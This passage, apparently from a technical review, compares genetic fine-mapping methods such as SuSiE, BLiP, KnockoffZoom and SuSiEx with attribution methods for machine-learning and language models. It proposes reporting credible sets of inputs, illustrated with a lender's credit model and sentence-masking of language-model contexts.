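When inputs act together, it may be impossible to describe their effect with one score per input. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the product of d inputs that are each 0 or 1. The product is 1 only if every input is 1, like the lender's "and" rule. The paper describes such inputs as one correlated group, but the theorem concerns how the function combines the inputs and would hold even if they were statistically independent.

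Suppose all the inputs are 1, and we want the scores to predict what happens when we set some of them to 0. The scores of the deleted inputs should add up to the fall in the output. With two inputs, deleting either one or both lowers the output by 1, so we would need

φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 1 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1,

which is impossible. Whatever scores we choose, the errors over the three deletions add up to at least 1.

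For larger products, You and colleagues express the smallest total error that single scores can have across all deletions as a linear program. They solved it for up to 20 inputs and conjecture, from a fitted curve, that the total grows exponentially. For an even number of inputs, the minimum is the number of ways to choose half of them, minus 1. That is 1 for two inputs and 184,755 for 20, so the total does grow exponentially. But the number of possible deletions grows even faster, so the average error per deletion falls from 0.33 for two inputs to 0.18 for 20.

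The result also depends on the test. If we start with every input at 0 and add them back, scores of zero are correct for every combination except the full set. To make single scores fail badly on this test too, You et al. use two overlapping groups, as in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. The best single scores give 1 to x₂ and 0 to the others, with a total error of 2.

Scores for groups avoid these errors. A group's score counts only while all its members are present, so one group with a score of 1 correctly predicts the effect of every deletion from a product. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} are enough, each with a score of 1. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m such terms needs at most m groups.

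This format also distinguishes the lender's two rules. The "and" rule needs one group, {income, ratio}, with a score of 1. The "or" rule is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so income and the ratio each get a score of 1 and the pair gets −1, which cancels the double counting. However, the number of groups can be very large. If any one of ten inputs were enough for a refusal, an exact description would take 1,023 groups, while a list of sufficient subsets would have ten entries.

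In practice, the Sum-of-Parts framework by You and colleagues learns a small number of groups. It leaves a trained model unchanged and adds two components. The first selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the input's features, and the original model makes a prediction from each group alone. The second gives the groups weights, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of these predictions.

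The weights and group predictions therefore describe the new prediction exactly, but the new model is less accurate than the original. The error rate rose from 9.7% to 26.7% on photographs from ImageNet-S, and from 31.8% to 36.6% on a reading comprehension task. Sum-of-Parts still matched or beat all the alternatives tested, which had error rates of at least 30.6% on the photographs. Its groups also overlapped more with the pictured objects than those of any alternative (0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the next best).

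You et al. also tested whether the choice of groups revealed the label. A separate network given only the shapes of the groups predicted the label with 0.1% accuracy, no better than chance, but reached 13.4% when given the shapes of one rival method's selections.

They also worked with cosmologists on networks that use simulated maps of matter to estimate the average density of matter in the universe and how unevenly it is spread. For average density, empty regions received 50.7% of the weight on average and dense clusters received 34.0%. For unevenness, the figures were 41.5% and 28.5%.

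A lender could use this method only if it made its decisions with the new model, since the groups do not explain the old one. The method also does not assign probabilities to the groups. A weight of 0.5 is a group's share in one prediction, and another training run might produce different groups.

### Groups with a limit on errors

Geneticists instead need groups because the data may not be enough to tell which member has an effect. Spector and Janson (2022), in *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, illustrate this with two variables with a correlation of 0.99. Only the first has an effect, and its coefficient is about 5 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A test of the pair detects the effect almost every time, but a test of the first variable alone detects it in fewer than 5% of studies.

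Reporting a separate interval for each coefficient would hide most of this information. In the same example, the 95% interval for each coefficient extends about 14 on either side of the estimate, so both intervals usually include zero. The interval for their sum extends only about 2 on either side.

It would be wasteful to merge the pair in every study, because with a much larger effect the data could identify the first variable. Spector and Janson's method, BLiP, lets the data decide. It needs a list of candidate groups and, for each group G, the probability p_G that at least one member has an effect. These probabilities can come from any Bayesian analysis. BLiP then chooses which groups to report, setting x_G to 1 for a reported group and 0 otherwise. It maximises

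the sum of p_G × x_G / (size of G),

so that a group of two counts half as much as a single variable. There are two constraints. No variable may appear in more than one reported group, and the expected share of false groups must not exceed a limit q. The second constraint is equivalent to

the sum of (1 − p_G − q) × x_G ≤ 0.

Suppose variables 1 and 2 are highly correlated, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.14, and the probability that at least one of them has an effect is 0.98. Variable 3 has a probability of 0.97. The main options are:

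| Groups reported | Expected share of false groups | Value |
|---|---|---|
| {1} and {3} | 9% | 1.82 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 2.5% | 1.46 |
| {3} only | 3% | 0.97 |

With a limit of 5%, BLiP reports {1, 2} and {3}. With a limit of 10%, it reports {1} and {3}, although the probability that variable 1 has an effect is only 85%. The stronger evidence for variable 3 brings the average error below the limit.

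This is reasonable for a long list of genetic findings, but it would mislead someone who cared only about variable 1. BLiP has another setting that requires each group to meet the limit by itself. With a 10% limit, that setting gives {1, 2} and {3}. It would be better for explaining a single decision.

Choosing between millions of overlapping groups is hard when each x_G must be 0 or 1. BLiP first allows fractions, which turns the task into an ordinary linear program that software can solve quickly. Nearly all the resulting values are 0 or 1, and BLiP then sets the remaining few to 0 or 1. It can therefore consider groups from thousands of clusterings, whereas hierarchical testing is usually limited to one tree.

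Spector and Janson applied BLiP to an existing SuSiE analysis of four traits in about 337,000 people from UK Biobank. BLiP increased the number of discoveries by 30% to 50% when each group was weighted by one divided by its size, and it took less than a minute of extra computing per trait. The unweighted number of groups rose by only 15% to 20%, so much of the gain came from smaller groups.

BLiP can improve on SuSiE's sets partly because it combines evidence from different single effects. Suppose two single effects each have a 0.8 probability of falling on variable 1 or 2. Neither effect alone gives a 95% set containing just those two variables. But if we treat the effects as independent, as SuSiE does, the probability that at least one falls there is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

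Separate studies supported 45% to 65% of BLiP's new discoveries, about the same share as for the original SuSiE findings. BLiP also kept to its error limit in simulations with real genotypes. But it relies entirely on the probabilities it receives, so its groups would inherit the overconfidence that Cui and colleagues found in SuSiE's PIPs. Spector and Janson suggest replacing p_G with a cautious lower bound when the probabilities are in doubt.

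They also used BLiP to locate stars in a crowded image from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, and checked the results against much sharper Hubble Space Telescope observations of the same stars. The probabilities came from a neural network, and the candidate groups were about 280 million circles of different sizes. The actual share of false circles was close to the chosen limit, or below it when the limit was high. This is good evidence that groups can have accurate error rates outside genetics, at least when the probabilities are well calibrated.

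### Artificial variables as controls

*Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome* (Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues, 2020) presents another approach, KnockoffZoom, which does not require a model of how variants affect a trait. It tests segments of the genome, starting with wide ones and moving to narrower ones. For each segment, it tests whether the variants inside are associated with the trait after accounting for the variants outside.

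The controls are artificial genotypes called knockoffs. A computer generates them with the same pattern of correlations as the real genotypes but without using the trait, so they cannot add any information about the trait beyond what the real genotypes contain. The analyst then measures the importance of each real segment and its knockoff together. If a segment has no effect of its own, its knockoff is as likely as the segment to get the higher importance score.

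The number of knockoffs that win therefore gives an estimate of the number of false discoveries. If 100 real segments beat their knockoffs by more than some margin, and four knockoffs beat their real segments by as much, the estimated share of false discoveries is (4 + 1)/100, or 5%. The mathematical guarantee requires the added 1. The analyst chooses the smallest margin that keeps this estimate below the limit.

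Correlation limits how narrow the segments can be. A knockoff of a single variant must have the same correlations with the neighbours as the real variant. If one neighbour is almost a perfect copy of the real variant, the knockoff must be almost a copy too, and the real variant can hardly score higher than its knockoff. A wider segment that includes the neighbour allows the knockoff to differ more, so the test can detect an effect but locates it less precisely.

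KnockoffZoom needs an accurate model of how the variants are correlated, but it does not assume that few variants have effects or that effects follow a particular distribution. Geneticists have well-established models of this correlation, which they call linkage disequilibrium. A lender would need a similar model of its applicants' incomes, debts and payment histories. The 5% would apply to the whole list of findings, so it would not give the probability that any particular finding was correct.

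## What evidence can separate correlated candidates

BLiP and KnockoffZoom report a group of variants when the data cannot separate its members. If two variants always occur together, a larger sample from the same population will not separate them either. Researchers need data from people in whom the variants are less correlated, knowledge of what each variant does, or an experiment that changes only one of them. Each of these kinds of evidence has a counterpart for predictive models.

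### Populations with different correlations

Two variants that people in one population usually inherit together may be almost uncorrelated in another, because populations have different histories. *Multi-ancestry meta-analysis of keloids uncovers novel susceptibility loci in diverse populations* studies keloids, which are scars that grow beyond the original wound. It reports that two variants in the region of the gene *DUSP10* have a squared correlation of 0.48 in people of European ancestry and 0.003 in people of African ancestry. If only the first variant were causal and its expected z-score were 6 in both groups, the second's would be 4.2 in the European-ancestry group and 0.3 in the African-ancestry group.

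Much smaller differences also help. In an earlier example, the causal variant A and its neighbour B had a correlation of 0.99 and scores of 6 and 5.94, and A's PIP was 0.58. Doubling the sample from the same population would raise A's PIP to only about 0.66. If the researchers instead added an equally large sample from a population where the correlation was 0.9, B's expected score there would be 5.4. Multiplying each variant's Bayes factors from the two populations would then give A a PIP of 0.97.

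*Fine-mapping across diverse ancestries drives the discovery of putative causal variants* (Yuan, Longchamps and colleagues, 2023) extends SuSiE to several populations. Its program, SuSiEx, assumes that each single effect comes from the same variant in every population, but allows the size of the effect to differ between populations and to be zero in some. It uses each population's own association results and correlations. If a variant is too rare to study in one population, that population does not contribute to the variant's PIP.

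To test the program, they simulated 500 data sets in regions averaging about 6,500 variants. One variant in each region affected the trait, explaining 0.1% of its variation. They started with 50,000 Europeans and compared the results of adding 50,000 people from different populations.

| People added to 50,000 Europeans | Causal variants with a PIP above 0.95 (out of 500) | Median size of 95% sets |
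|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 |
| 50,000 Europeans | 26 | 8 |
| 50,000 East Asians | 44 | 7 |
| 50,000 Africans | 78 | 5 |

Coverage stayed at about 95% for all the combinations. The African sample helped most because correlations in African populations extend over shorter stretches of DNA. But even with that sample, only 16% of the causal variants had a PIP above 0.95.

A common shortcut is to combine the populations in one meta-analysis, average their correlations and run ordinary SuSiE. In the simulations, this reduced power and coverage. Fine-mapping each population separately and combining the results was safer but less precise. With 200,000 Europeans and 200,000 Africans, the median set from this approach had four variants, compared with two for SuSiEx.

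Rossen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit with a newer program, MultiSuSiE, in simulations based on genomes from All of Us, a large American health study. A sample of 108,000 people, split equally among African, Latino and European ancestries, gave more power than one of 109,000 people of European ancestry. MultiSuSiE also had more power than SuSiEx.

These methods can compare populations only where a variant is common enough in more than one of them. In the keloid study, SuSiEx found eight variants with a PIP above 0.9, but only two were represented in all three populations.

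The counterpart for a model is data in which its inputs are less correlated. Suppose applicants with low incomes nearly always have high debt ratios in a lender's home market, but often have low ones in a region with cheap housing. A model that uses only income and one that uses only the ratio would make similar predictions in the home market but different ones in the new region. The lender could run its existing model on applicants from the new region to see which input it relies on. Because these applicants are real people, the test avoids unrealistic inputs.

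Training on such data also shrinks the Rashomon set, because a model that relies on the wrong input loses more accuracy when the inputs are less correlated.

The new region may differ in other ways, however. If jobs there are less secure, low income might predict default more strongly than it does in the original region. A lender also sees repayments only from people it accepted, so it may have few outcomes for the most informative applicants.

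### Knowledge of what variants do

The examples so far have given every variant the same prior probability. In general, a PIP is proportional to the prior probability times the Bayes factor. If two perfectly correlated variants have the same Bayes factor, their PIPs differ only if their priors do. If one was ten times as likely to be causal beforehand, the PIPs are 10/11 and 1/11, or 0.91 and 0.09.

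Like the genome-wide program SBayesRC, PolyFun, a program from 2020, gives a variant a higher prior probability if similar variants elsewhere in the genome tend to matter more for the trait. It uses 187 annotations, which are labels or measurements describing each variant's surroundings, such as whether the DNA there has stayed nearly the same over millions of years of evolution. PolyFun estimates how much each annotation contributes to the trait's heritability across the genome, then sets each variant's prior in proportion to the variant's predicted contribution. To avoid using the same associations twice, it sets the priors for odd-numbered chromosomes with data from even-numbered ones, and vice versa.

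PolyFun's developers applied it with SuSiE to 49 traits in UK Biobank, averaging 318,000 people per trait. They found 3,025 variant-trait pairs with a PIP above 0.95, over 32% more than with SuSiE alone. In 121 regions, PolyFun gave a common variant a PIP above 0.95 although SuSiE alone gave no variant a PIP above 0.5.

The larger number does not show that the new PIPs are right, because any uneven prior can break a tie. If two variants are tied, a prior ratio of 19 to 1 gives the favoured one a PIP of 0.95, whether or not it is causal. Simulations provide better evidence. In them, PolyFun with SuSiE found over 25% more causal variants at this threshold than SuSiE alone, without a significant excess of false discoveries. The main simulations favoured PolyFun because the effects depended on the annotations it uses, but PolyFun was also tested in cases where the assumed pattern was wrong.

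For a fitted model, the most useful outside knowledge is about how the model works. If none of the trees in a lender's model splits on income, income cannot have affected the decision, however strongly it correlates with the ratio. Knowledge about borrowers would not show which input the model used, even if it gave an economist good reason to believe that heavy debts cause more defaults than low incomes do.

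### Networks trained on DNA sequence

Neural networks can also supply priors if they learn from something other than people's genotypes. Sharma and colleagues trained their networks on differences between people. If two variants always occur together, no training example for such a network contains one without the other.

A network trained on DNA sequence learns from differences between places in the genome. SpliceAI, for example, uses the sequence around a position to predict whether a cell will cut RNA there during splicing. It learns to recognize cutting sites from many examples across the genome, not from data on which variants people tend to inherit together.

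To assess a variant, an analyst runs the model on the surrounding sequence twice, once with each version of the variant, and compares the predictions. The rest of the sequence, including any correlated neighbours, stays the same. The analyst can do this for every variant in a credible set.

Wang, Connelly and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with fine-mapping in *Integrating single-cell sQTL mapping with deep-learning splicing prediction identifies causal variants*. They measured splicing in cells from 96 people, with and without influenza infection, and scored the associated variants with SpliceAI and a similar network, Pangolin. At 267 splice junctions, at least one network predicted a substantial effect for an associated variant. At 185 of these junctions (69%), the variant was also in SuSiE's 95% credible set.

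The team's final list had 57 variants that were in a credible set and had high scores from both networks. Only 25 of them had the highest PIP for their signal, so the networks often supported a different member of the set than SuSiE did. This is not surprising, because with only 96 people SuSiE had little data to rank the members. In the main analysis the team looked only for agreement between the methods, but in a supplementary analysis they used the networks' scores as priors in SuSiE.

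*SuSiNE* (Callahan and Zhu, 2026) also uses the direction of the predicted effect. Suppose people who carry two tied variants have higher activity in a nearby gene, and a network predicts that one variant raises the activity and the other lowers it. The first variant is the better candidate, even if the predicted effects are the same size. In simulations, SuSiNE found causal variants substantially more often than standard SuSiE. In real data on gene activity, it changed which variants looked responsible at several locations, but Callahan and Zhu describe these results as limited.

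Predicted directions can be wrong. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* (Sun, Mews and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from two networks, Borzoi and Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, with measurements of gene activity in blood from 668 people. For variants within 3,000 letters of a gene's start, the predicted direction matched the observed association only 50% to 55% of the time. This is little or no better than chance, but many of these variants probably had no effect of their own and were just neighbours of causal ones. For such variants, even a perfect network's predictions would often fail to match the observed association.

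The networks did much better on variants with a PIP of at least 0.9. Near the start of genes, the correlation between AlphaGenome's predictions and the observed effects rose from 0.14 to 0.75 in African American participants, and from 0.11 to 0.80 in non-Hispanic White participants. These figures come from few variants.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the networks gave larger scores to high-PIP variants than to comparison variants at similar distances from a gene. When the comparison variants had PIPs between 0.01 and 0.9, the high-PIP variant had the larger score in 65% to 78% of pairs, depending on the network and ancestry group. Some comparison variants may also have been causal, so even a perfect network might not have reached 100%. The result suggests that the scores are useful for adjusting a prior but much too unreliable to choose the causal variant by themselves.

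### When the prior is wrong

Networks tend to miss certain kinds of variant. In the splicing study, they were better at identifying variants with large effects. SpliceAI predicts only effects on splicing, so it would give a low score to a variant that changed how much RNA a gene produced. If that variant were causal and had a correlated neighbour near a splice site, a prior based on SpliceAI might strongly favour the neighbour.

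Suppose variant A is causal and scores 6, while B scores 5.94, but the prior favours B by 100 to 1. The data favour A by only about 1.4 to 1, so B's PIP is 0.99 and the 95% credible set contains only B. With 15 times the sample size and both scores at their expected values, A's PIP would be only 0.67, compared with more than 0.99 under equal priors. If the variants were perfectly correlated, B's PIP would stay at 0.99 at any sample size.

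A PIP of 0.99 looks the same whether it comes from the data or from the prior. Repeating the analysis in a larger sample may not reveal the error, because the same prior would favour the same wrong variant. An analyst should therefore report the PIPs with and without the prior. In this example, B's PIP would fall to 0.42 under equal priors, showing that its high PIP depended on the prior.

### Testing variants in the laboratory

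An experiment can change one variant without changing its neighbours. Li and Zhou describe reporter assays and gene editing as two common ways to follow up fine-mapping.

In a reporter assay, researchers make two copies of the DNA around a variant, one with each version of the variant. They attach each copy to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, and put both into cells. Since the copies differ only at the variant, a reliable difference in activity must be due to the variant. A massively parallel reporter assay tests tens of thousands of variants in one experiment.

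*Editing GWAS* describes an experiment that tested 32,373 variants from 3,642 regions associated with gene activity. Only 842 variants, or 2.6%, showed a difference between their two versions. Most of the rest were probably neighbours with no effect. But if every region had a causal variant among those tested, the assay must have missed more than three-quarters of the causal variants.

Assays can still shorten a list of candidates considerably. *Massively parallel reporter assays of melanoma risk variants identify MX2* started with an average of 52 highly correlated candidates in each of 20 regions. The assay identified 39 variants that affected gene activity across 14 of the regions (about 2.8 each) and none in the other six.

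The more candidates there are, the more likely a positive result is to be false. *Cell type and condition specific functional annotation*, a study of schizophrenia variants, estimated that its assay had a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 9%. Suppose the causal variant changes gene activity and its neighbours do not. If two variants are equally likely to be causal and only one tests positive, its probability of being causal rises from 50% to about 93%. But with 52 equally likely candidates, the assay will flag an average of 4.6 non-causal neighbours and will flag the causal variant only 55% of the time, so about nine in ten positive results will be false. An assay is therefore much more informative after fine-mapping has produced a short credible set.

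Reporter assays can also test whether a prior improves fine-mapping. In *A machine-learning framework to characterize functional disease architectures and prioritize disease variants*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict effect sizes from annotations and used its predictions to adjust SuSiE's PIPs. They looked at 3,323 credible sets in which this changed the top-ranked variant. Of the new top variants, 20.8% had affected gene activity in an earlier reporter assay, compared with 10.7% of the ones they replaced.

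This suggests the prior helped, but the test is partly circular. Many of the annotations describe DNA that regulates genes, and variants in such DNA are more likely to affect a reporter gene whether or not they affect the disease. In addition, about 79% of the new top variants showed no effect in the assay, though some may act only in other cell types or in ways the assay does not measure.

Gene editing changes a variant in its natural place in the genome. The splicing team used it to test one of their 57 variants, in the gene *PARP2*. The networks' scores and the splicing data suggested that one version of the variant, the letter A, created a new cutting site that would make the protein 13 amino acids longer. The team edited lung cells that normally have a G there. Cells with the A made the longer protein, and influenza infected a larger share of them than of cells with the G.

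The edit is strong evidence that the variant itself changes the protein. The evidence on infection is weaker because the team compared only two cell lines, which may have differed in other ways after being grown separately. The largest genetic study of influenza also found no association between this variant and people's reported infections. The team chose this variant partly for its high score, so this result does not show how many of the other 56 are causal.

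### Changing one input of a model

For a fitted model, the equivalent experiment is to change one input and run the model again. This is much easier than editing a cell, and a model with no random element always gives the same output for the same inputs.

Take the refused applicant from the introduction, whose actual figures are in the first row below. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and gets these outputs from its model:

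| Monthly income | Debt-to-income ratio | Debt payments implied | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 45% | $1,350 | 24% |
| $4,500 | 45% | $2,025 | 23% |
| $3,000 | 30% | $900 | 17% |
| $4,500 | 30% | $1,350 | 16% |

Lowering the ratio reverses the refusal, but raising the income alone does not. The four runs separate the effects of the two inputs for these values, so the lender doesn't need to report "income or the ratio". The last run, which changes both, is needed because the inputs could be redundant, in which case only changing both would reverse the decision.

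The second run describes someone who could exist, but not this applicant after a pay rise, because the rise would also lower the ratio. The last run shows the effect of the rise on this applicant.

Some combinations of inputs are impossible. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal for anyone who could apply for a loan. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) then give every applicant the same output. But if the lender raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged, the outputs rise by 1, 0 and 101 respectively. These results correctly describe the formulas and would answer a question about which inputs each one uses. They would not help an applicant decide what to change, because no applicant can change one input without the other.

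Changing a number in the computer also doesn't show what causes defaults. To learn that, the lender would have to change something for real borrowers, for example by offering a randomly chosen group a longer repayment period. This would lower their monthly payments, and therefore their debt ratios, without changing their incomes. A difference in defaults between this group and other borrowers would be evidence about the effect of lower payments, although the longer period might also affect defaults in other ways.

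## Building and checking a credible set for one model decision

The lender needed only four runs to separate income from the debt-to-income ratio. Even with a dozen inputs, each kept or replaced with an acceptable value, 4,096 runs would cover every combination. A typical credit model can do that in seconds, so the lender does not need a credible set.

Other models have far more inputs. If a language model answers a question from a 98-sentence article, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to keep some sentences and delete the rest, and running the model on each version takes time and money. After a few dozen runs, an analyst may have good evidence that one of several sentences affected the answer without knowing which one. A credible set is a natural way to report this.

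Nobody appears to have published an analysis that fits SuSiE to a neural network's masked inputs. The closest work uses similar tools for other purposes. *Multi-scale inference of genetic trait architecture using biologically annotated neural networks* calculates PIPs for a network's inputs, but only for networks built with suitable prior distributions on the weights. *BEATRICE* uses a neural network to do the fine-mapping. The review *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms* suggests comparing a model's explanations with credible sets from genetic data. Sarpong and Commey list a principled account of uncertainty in attributions among the field's open problems.

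### Surrogate models of masked text

The first half of the procedure already exists. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to make a particular statement. Their method is a local surrogate:

1. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and give the model what remains.
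2. Record the probability p that the model would still generate its original statement, and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times with new random deletions.
4. Fit a lasso with one variable per sentence, equal to 1 if the sentence was kept and 0 if not. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

In their example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough for a good fit. Two sentences accounted for most of the change in the output, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. On three benchmarks, attributions from 32 runs matched or beat those based on gradients, attention weights, and deleting one sentence at a time.

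The method works well when few sentences matter and their effects add up, which SuSiE also assumes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give evidence that few sentences matter, but they count a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changes the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more. If two sentences give the same fact, deleting just one may change the probability too little for either to count.

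Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses smaller models as stand-ins and tests the text hierarchically. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) deletes text from many training examples to learn which of a model's attention heads are good indicators of influence. Attention heads are components that control how much the model draws on each earlier word. The method can then score a new text without any deletions. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) still uses the lasso for shorter prompts, of about 15 to 24 sentences.

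*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to fine-mapping because it replaces the lasso with a Bayesian regression. Its method, CAMAB, starts with a normal prior on each sentence's effect. Before each run, it draws a random set of effects from the current posterior distribution, keeps the sentences whose drawn effects are positive, and deletes the rest. It therefore uses most of its 20 to 60 runs to test sentences that might matter. It ends with a joint probability distribution for all the effects but returns only their averages, as a ranking.

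Geneticists also fit surrogate models to neural networks. In *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) altered a DNA sequence many times and modelled how the network's predictions changed.

### From masks to credible sets

The analyst first has to decide which of the three questions to answer. Randomly masking one model's inputs shows what that model uses. To learn what other equally accurate models would use, the analyst would have to retrain the model many times and mask the inputs of each version. To study causes in the world, the analyst should fit SuSiE to real outcomes, such as which borrowers defaulted, rather than to the model's outputs.

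For a fitted model, the procedure would have five steps. The first two are published practice, and the other three are an untested proposal.

1. Divide the input into units, such as sentences, and choose the output to explain.
2. Mask the units at random many times and record the output.
3. Fit SuSiE instead of the lasso, with the masks as the variables and the recorded outputs as the outcome.
4. Report each credible set with its probability and purity, and the share of the variation in the output that the fit leaves unexplained.
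5. Run the model on every combination of the units in the sets. If the sets contain five sentences in total, this takes 32 runs with the other sentences present and 32 more with them deleted.

The choice of units matters in the first step. In tests on prompts with repeated information, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that masking methods gave nearly all the credit to the user's question, because the model could not answer without it. An analyst studying the influence of the article should leave the question unmasked throughout.

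The existing software can do the third step unchanged, since it accepts any table of variables. But Stephens Lab's *Package 'susieR'* recommends the software for highly correlated variables with few effects, and independent masks are almost uncorrelated. The purity filter, which requires correlations of at least 0.5, would therefore discard almost every set of more than one sentence, including those that correctly reflect the analyst's uncertainty.

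The analyst would need a different way to remove uninformative sets. McCreight's *Post-hoc credible-set filtering without an LD reference* describes a filter for geneticists who have no correlation data. The filter uses only the probabilities that SuSiE assigns to the variables for each single effect. Purity would still be worth reporting, because a low value means the analyst can easily separate the candidates with more runs.

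The report should also give the prior probabilities. *Which Text Matters* (2026), which calculates PIPs for terms in central bank communications, starts every term at 0.5, so a PIP near 0.5 means the data provide no evidence either way. In SuSiE with 98 sentences and up to ten effects, each sentence starts at about 0.1, so a PIP of 0.5 is substantial evidence that the sentence matters. *Which Text Matters* also recommends reporting the probability that none of the variables has an effect. A language model may have answered from memory and ignored the article, in which case the correct number of credible sets is zero.

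### The number of queries

The error formula for two correlated variants also gives the number of runs, or queries, that an analyst needs to tell two inputs apart. Suppose that only one of two sentences matters. Let its mask be 1 when the sentence is present and −1 when it is deleted, and suppose the output is 0.3 noise standard deviations above its average in the first case and 0.3 below it in the second. After n queries, the expected z-score of this sentence is 0.3√n. If the masks of the two sentences have a correlation of r, the wrong sentence gets the higher score 5% of the time when

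n = 2 × 1.645² / [0.3² × (1 − r)], or about 60/(1 − r).

| Correlation between the masks | Queries needed | Queries that delete exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 1,200 | 30 |
| 1 | No number is enough | 0 |

An analyst might accept a correlation of 0.95 between the deletions of two sentences to keep the masked inputs realistic. For example, if one sentence introduces a person and the next begins with "She", deleting only the first leaves a puzzling text, so the analyst might nearly always delete them together. Similarly, a lender might avoid test applications with implausible combinations of income and debt.

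Queries that keep or delete both sentences provide no information about which one matters. At a correlation of 0.95, 39 of every 40 queries are of this kind. The number of useful queries, which keep one sentence and delete the other, is 30, the same as with independent masks. An analyst willing to use slightly odd texts could therefore run just those 30. A geneticist with two highly correlated variants, however, has to find people who carry only one of them.

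When two inputs always vary together, the experiment can't separate their effects, so the analyst should give them a single mask. A credible set would then contain both, with PIPs that reflect only the prior.

Sixty queries are enough for two candidates, but an article with 98 sentences and independent masks needs about 230 for the same 5% error, because the sentence that matters has to outscore 97 others. The increase is modest because the calculation assumes that only one sentence matters. Chugh and colleagues instead estimate a separate effect for every input, and their proven guarantee requires a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs.

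The 32 queries in the Antarctic example would have been too few to locate a sentence with an effect of 0.3. Its expected z-score would be only 1.7, and a 95% credible set would probably contain most of the article. The two sentences in that example had much larger effects relative to the noise, so SuSiE would probably have returned two one-sentence sets. The lasso would rank some sentence first in either case.

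Small experiments also create correlations by chance. With 32 random masks for 98 sentences, a given sentence will typically have a correlation of nearly 0.5, positive or negative, with at least one other. If the analyst tested each sentence separately, one that the model ignored could therefore seem to have a strong effect, much as a variant does when it is correlated with a causal neighbour. SuSiE accounts for these correlations, so it would be most useful in experiments this small. With 230 queries, a sentence's largest chance correlation typically falls below 0.2.

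### Where the analogy with fine-mapping fails

The query counts assume random noise, but many models have none. A language model assigns the same probability to a fixed statement each time the analyst gives it the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the effects of 98 sentences were purely additive, 99 well-chosen queries would determine all of them exactly.

The fit is imperfect because the sentences interact, and SuSiE treats the resulting errors as noise. Repeating a query does not reduce these errors, but a query with a different mask provides new information. SuSiE's probabilities describe what an analyst can conclude from a random selection of masks. They are trustworthy only if the errors behave roughly like independent draws from a normal distribution, which nobody has established for this use.

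Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use the absence of noise to estimate the effect of deleting each token (roughly, each word) of a prompt alone. They assume that the model is "stable", which roughly means that the effects of interactions shrink rapidly as more tokens are involved. Halving the error then takes only slightly more than twice as many queries, compared with four times as many in ordinary random sampling. The number of queries does not grow with the length of the prompt, and they prove that no method of the same general kind can do much better. They warn that surrogates such as ContextCite have no comparable guarantee and can fail when parts of the text interact.

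Their method needs access to the model's internals because it partially masks words and calculates gradients. It also has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores, which can be zero for both copies of a repeated fact.

Randomly masking half the text works better when a sentence has two copies. Suppose either copy is enough for the model to give its original answer, and the output is 1 when it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The best additive fit gives both copies the same positive coefficient and explains two-thirds of the variation in the output. With enough queries, SuSiE would return two sets of one sentence each. But it would return the same two sets, and leave the same third of the variation unexplained, if the model needed both sentences. BayesLIME similarly couldn't distinguish the lender's "or" rule from its "and" rule.

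More copies are harder to detect. With five, a single copy makes a difference only when the mask has removed the other four, which happens in one query out of 16, and the additive fit explains just 16% of the variation. Deleting more of the text helps. If the analyst keeps each sentence only 20% of the time, the other four copies are all absent in 41% of queries. But heavy deletion makes it harder to find sentences that the model needs in combination. If an answer depends on three sentences, the effect of one appears only when the other two are present, and the share of queries where they are falls from 25% to 4%.

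An analyst could add variables for pairs of sentences by multiplying their masks. With masks of 1 and −1, the product has a negative coefficient if either sentence alone is enough and a positive one if the model needs both. An article of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, which would require many more queries. Testing combinations of only the sentences in the credible sets, as in the fifth step, would take fewer. When there are too many combinations to run, the analyst could use Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient subsets.

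The fifth step also helps readers distinguish uncertainty from redundancy. Suppose sentences 5 and 40 give the same date. After 40 queries, SuSiE might return the set {5, 40} because the analyst does not yet know which sentence the model uses. After 1,000 queries, it might return {5} and {40} as separate sets because the model can use either sentence. A reader could easily mistake the first result for the second.

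CAMAB's posterior correlations between sentences can be misread in a similar way. They depend only on which sentences the program kept in each query, so the language model's outputs affect them only by influencing which queries come next. A strong correlation therefore means that the queries have not separated the two sentences' effects. Pan and colleagues report that the correlations tend to be strongest within a subtopic and interpret them as showing which sentences can substitute for each other, but a strong correlation is not evidence that either sentence would be enough.

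Another approach, used in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, gives a passage credit only for information that the rest of the text does not contain, so that repeated passages do not accumulate credit. This helps find unique evidence, but if the answer depends on a date that appears in two sentences, both could receive very little credit.

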